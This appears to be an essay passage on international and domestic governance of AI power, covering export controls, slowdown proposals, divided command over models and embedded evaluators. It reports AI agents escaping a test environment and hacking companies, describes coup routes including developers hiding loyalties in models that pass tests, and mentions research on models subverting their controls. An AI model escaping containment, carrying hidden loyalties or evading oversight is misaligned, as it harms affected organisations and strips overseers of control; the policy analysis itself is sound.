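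A developer that sells access to a model instead of publishing its weights can share the benefits and still cut a customer off later, much as a reactor's fuel supplier can. A bargain like the nuclear one is therefore possible for AI, but it is worse for both sides. The customer gets all the model's general abilities, including those useful for coercion, for as long as access lasts, and the supplier gains leverage over the customer. Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, wants open-weight models for poorer countries because of this leverage, but concedes that the models' equalising potential and security risks are inseparable.

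After these corrections, the argument no longer shows that a society must hold back civilian AI to contain the power it brings, but it does show that an agreement cannot depend on why someone has a model. The main proposals differ over what to control instead.

### Regulating conduct

Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states regulate one another's behaviour, because inspecting what they possess would expose too much. Such rules don't require access to anyone's model. A deliberate attack on civilians is a war crime whether a person or a model picked the target, and that rule stays relevant as models improve. The United States and the Soviet Union took this approach in their 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement. It didn't limit warships, but it set rules for how crews behaved near each other and banned them from simulating attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at the other side's ships. Each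 crew could see whether the other complied.

Such rules can prevent some harm, although critics object that they act only after it occurs. Fear of punishment can deter people from causing harm, and a legislature can also forbid the preparations. For example, it could ban the police from connecting phone records to a model without a court order.

Detection is a bigger problem. Sailors can see a gun pointed at them, but people may never find out that a ministry has used AI to sort their messages, and the victim of a cyberattack may not be able to prove who did it. Rules on conduct also protect least against the largest abuses, because they need someone strong enough to enforce them. A government that used AI to take control of the courts and the army would have removed the people who could punish it.

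### Treating AI as a technology that will spread

Horowitz and Kahn think the nuclear analogy misdirects policy. They describe the non-proliferation regime as essentially an export cartel, which works only if its members control something nobody else can get without them. Plutonium and enriched uranium meet that condition. In AI, chips come closest to meeting it, but people smuggle them, Chinese companies may in time learn to make them, and better algorithms reduce the need for them. Export controls also give the excluded country a reason to find substitutes. In this view, governments gain time from the controls and should decide what to do with it.

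Gomes cites a case in which American prosecutors broke up a smuggling network that had moved at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. At about $30,000 each, that is some 5,300 chips. The training run in the earlier example, which took 96 days on 30,000 chips, would take about a year and a half on that many. The ministry sorting 50 million messages a day would need less than a twentieth of them, even with an inefficient system. Horowitz and Kahn therefore underrate chips as a barrier to training the best models, but they are right that chips are a weak barrier to most everyday coercion.

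They would adapt institutions that set standards in particular fields rather than create an "IAEA for AI". Their examples include the US Food and Drug Administration, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU). This has practical advantages because these bodies already exist and know their industries, and most uses of AI are closer to medicine or aviation than to war.

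Toner reaches a similar view from a security perspective in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She proposes making the most of "adaptation buffers", the time between a dangerous ability's first appearance and its wide availability. She considers this more realistic and less authoritarian than trying to keep the ability from everyone else. When Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos Preview, its partners used such a buffer to repair software while few others had the model. A legislature could use one to pass a law on surveillance.

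However, the bodies that Horowitz and Kahn hold up as models mostly exclude coercive uses. The treaty that created ICAO excludes aircraft in military, customs and police service. The ITU's constitution lets members run military radio as they like. The EU's AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The aviation exemption causes little confusion because anyone can tell a fighter from an airliner, but the AI exemption depends on the same distinction between uses that outsiders find hard to check. Horowitz and Kahn can answer that governments have separate policies for testing weapons, but those policies do not cover a police force using a chatbot and a database.

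### Slowing the frontier

A government that cannot separate a model's civilian uses from its coercive ones can still limit how powerful models become, or how quickly. Such a limit does not require judging what a model will be used for, and it gives legislatures, courts and software owners time to prepare. However, it delays access to more powerful models for hospitals and armies alike.

Support for a slowdown grew in the summer of 2026. On 21 July OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a closed test environment and hacked into at least two companies. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports Altman saying that the incident forced OpenAI to pause its training. *Pacing the Frontier* appeared a week later and now has 1,386 signatures from employees of leading AI companies. Willison (2026) reports that Amodei signed it.

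The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown, because competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown. Game theorists call this situation a prisoner's dilemma. All the companies might prefer to develop AI more slowly, but each does better by moving fast whatever the others do.

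Two months later, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for an actual slowdown, arguing that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks can keep up. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside companies, having industry and democratic governments jointly control the pace, and holding talks with China on safety while keeping export controls. In November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a law that would require risk assessments, testing and embedded evaluators, limit how far AI may speed up its own development, and control the overall pace of frontier development. American states could set stricter requirements. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, approves of Amodei's insistence that companies also stay liable for harm they cause through carelessness.

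The most concrete proposal is a wait of 60 to 90 days between training a new leading model and using it for AI research inside the company. Amodei calls this a "control rod", as in a reactor. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested it in a forecasting model built by the AI Futures Project, a research group. In that model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and the 14-day wait that Anthropic has adopted as an experiment delayed it by 37 days. In September Amodei had hoped for "an extra year or two". The delays are short because researchers carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse, though any such forecast rests on uncertain assumptions about how much AI speeds up research.

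Others want to slow AI development much more. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the industry to a car near the Grand Canyon in thick fog and says the driver needs to stop. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, expects that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so he would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international deal. If China refused, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing the lead.

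Amodei rejects a halt as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Anthropic has delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei calling the delay "very substantial" when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

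Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the AI industry should be allowed to regulate itself, and points out that Amodei proposed slowing a race his own company was winning. Even if Amodei is sincere, a limit on everyone's speed keeps the competitors in their current order, and his plan deliberately keeps China behind. Whether that contains power or entrenches it depends on what the leaders do with their lead.

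An international agency would take the decision away from the companies. Belfield would start with national rules, under which a developer submits a risk assessment before a large training run and may later need a regulator's approval. An International AI Agency would harmonise and monitor these rules and spread the benefits of AI, the two jobs the IAEA does for nuclear energy. Eventually the United States and its allies might train the largest models in one joint project with industry. Belfield argues that this project could be more legitimate and less prone to misuse than one run by a company or a single state. The project would still put the best model under one organisation, so its members would need strong rules about how any of them may use the model.

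Slowing frontier AI development also doesn't stop governments from using the models they already have for surveillance or targeting, though it can slow the growth of the gap between those who hold the best AI and everyone else.

### Dividing command over the model

Control of a powerful model can be too concentrated even if its uses are lawful. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, compares the heads of AI companies to the American president, who can order a nuclear launch without anyone else's agreement. Each of these executives can decide to release a model that others may later use to harm millions. Gibbons finds the nuclear analogy helpful to the extent that it draws attention to the danger of giving one person so much responsibility. Some members of Congress want to limit the president's authority to use nuclear weapons first, and in some other nuclear-armed countries more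 than one person makes the decision.

Launch authority is closer to the power to decide what an unrestricted model does before anyone outside has access to it than to the power to release the model, because a launch order uses a capability while a release gives it to others. Nuclear practice also suggests that a two-person rule may do little to constrain the person in charge. Two American officers must act together to fire a land-based missile, which stops one of them from firing it without orders, but nobody has to approve the president's order. A company or ministry could likewise require two people to approve each use of an unrestricted model. This would constrain junior staff well but do little to constrain a leader who can dismiss both approvers.

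Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) look at the extreme case in *AI-Enabled Coups*. They argue that AI more capable than people could let a very small group seize power, even in an established democracy, because coups have always needed the cooperation of many people. They describe three routes:

| Route to power | What AI changes | Main remedies |
|---|---|---|
| A leader replaces soldiers and officials with AI loyal to that leader | Fewer people can refuse an order | Build government AI to follow the law and refuse to help with a coup |
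| A developer hides a loyalty in systems that others rely on | The systems pass tests and later serve someone else | Audit models for hidden loyalties; buy from several independent suppliers |
| A few people have sole use of exceptional skill in strategy, persuasion, weapons design or hacking | Nobody else can match them or see what they are doing | Share access with several bodies; strengthen outside oversight |

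The scenario assumes AI that can do most of the work of an army or a civil service, which today's models cannot do. But the risk grows before AI can do everything, because with each job it takes over, there is one fewer person who might refuse an order.

Some of the remedies conflict. Buying from several suppliers protects a government against one that has tampered with its product, but it also makes each supplier easier to replace. The Pentagon could reject Anthropic's exclusions because other suppliers would accept the Pentagon's terms. AI that refuses unlawful orders also faces a legal problem, because the D.C. Circuit has upheld a supplier's designation as a risk partly on the grounds that its models might decline to do what the military asks. People who attempt coups also usually claim to be acting lawfully, and a model would have to judge that claim in the middle of a crisis.

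Surveillance law is a more ordinary way to divide command, since it requires an agency to get a judge's approval before it can obtain the data. In April 2024 the US House of Representatives passed a bill that would have stopped agencies from buying personal data that they otherwise need a court order to get, but the Senate did not pass it in that Congress. Such a law would restrain any agency that obeys the courts, whichever AI model it uses, including an open-weight one. It would not protect people in countries where the courts answer to the government.

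### Assessors inside the laboratories

Independent assessors could watch the people who run the most powerful models. Anthropic has begun to work with embedded evaluators, who are outsiders with access like an employee's. OpenAI followed on 16 November, reaching agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*).

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) calls OpenAI's pilot much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees but praises the choice of assessors. Transluce's staff will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's internal alignment tests, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Apollo will have six people there for four months, with defined limits on what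 they may see. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses Apollo's right to tell the public what those limits were. That right is valuable because a report that doesn't disclose its gaps could falsely reassure people.

These assessors work closer to daily operations than IAEA inspectors do, but they have weaker rights. They are there because the company agreed, and no treaty or, so far, federal law requires it to keep them. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if assessors lack access or resources, or if companies give their findings little weight.

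The assessors are also looking for a danger other than people using AI to gain power. Apollo will study whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' controls, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind such attempts. This might expose a loyalty that someone had hidden in a model, but it would not reveal a chief executive or an official who openly instructs an obedient model to help them gain power, because that model isn't subverting its controls. An assessor could find such misuse only by examining who has used the unrestricted versions, and for what.

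### Concentration, spread and models kept inside the company

Restricting access leaves power with the few who keep it, but widening access gives that power to more people who might abuse it. The right balance depends on the kind of harm. A single hostile user can carry out a cyberattack, so the danger grows with the number of users. Suppose each organisation with an unrestricted model has an independent 1% chance of misusing it. With five organisations, the chance that at least one misuses it is about 5%. With 200, roughly the number in Anthropic's Project Glasswing after its expansion, the chance is 87%. The 1% is invented, but with any similar figure the risk still rises quickly as organisations are added.

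A seizure of power, by contrast, succeeds only if nobody else can detect or resist it, so every additional body with a comparable model makes it harder. Publishing the weights would provide that protection but also bring the full risk of misuse. Sharing access among several bodies, as Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar suggest, offers a better balance, provided the developer keeps the weights and the users have reasons to check one another. For example, a parliament, an audit office and the courts might each have access to the model that the executive uses. Glasswing shows that a developer can serve many organisations without publishing the weights. But Anthropic chose its partners in order to protect software, and the US government later showed that it could order the company to suspend access altogether.

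A model a company keeps for internal use poses the least risk of public misuse but gives the greatest advantage to people inside the company. Outsiders may not know what it can do, so they cannot adapt their defences or laws to it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that some of the most severe risks of losing control may arise during internal use, often long before release. Outside testers have usually seen only the finished version, shortly before launch. Apollo argues that testing at that stage could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face, one of the companies that OpenAI's agents hacked.

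Rules that take effect at release therefore come too late for this problem. California's SB 53 goes somewhat further by requiring large developers to send the state summaries of how they assess catastrophic risk from internal use. But the law defines such risk by deaths and property damage, which would not cover a quiet gain in political influence. Anthropic's 14-day wait also applies to internal use, but only to research on making future models more capable. The company has not promised to avoid using the new model for other work during those two weeks, such as finding flaws in other people's software or planning the company's dealings with governments.
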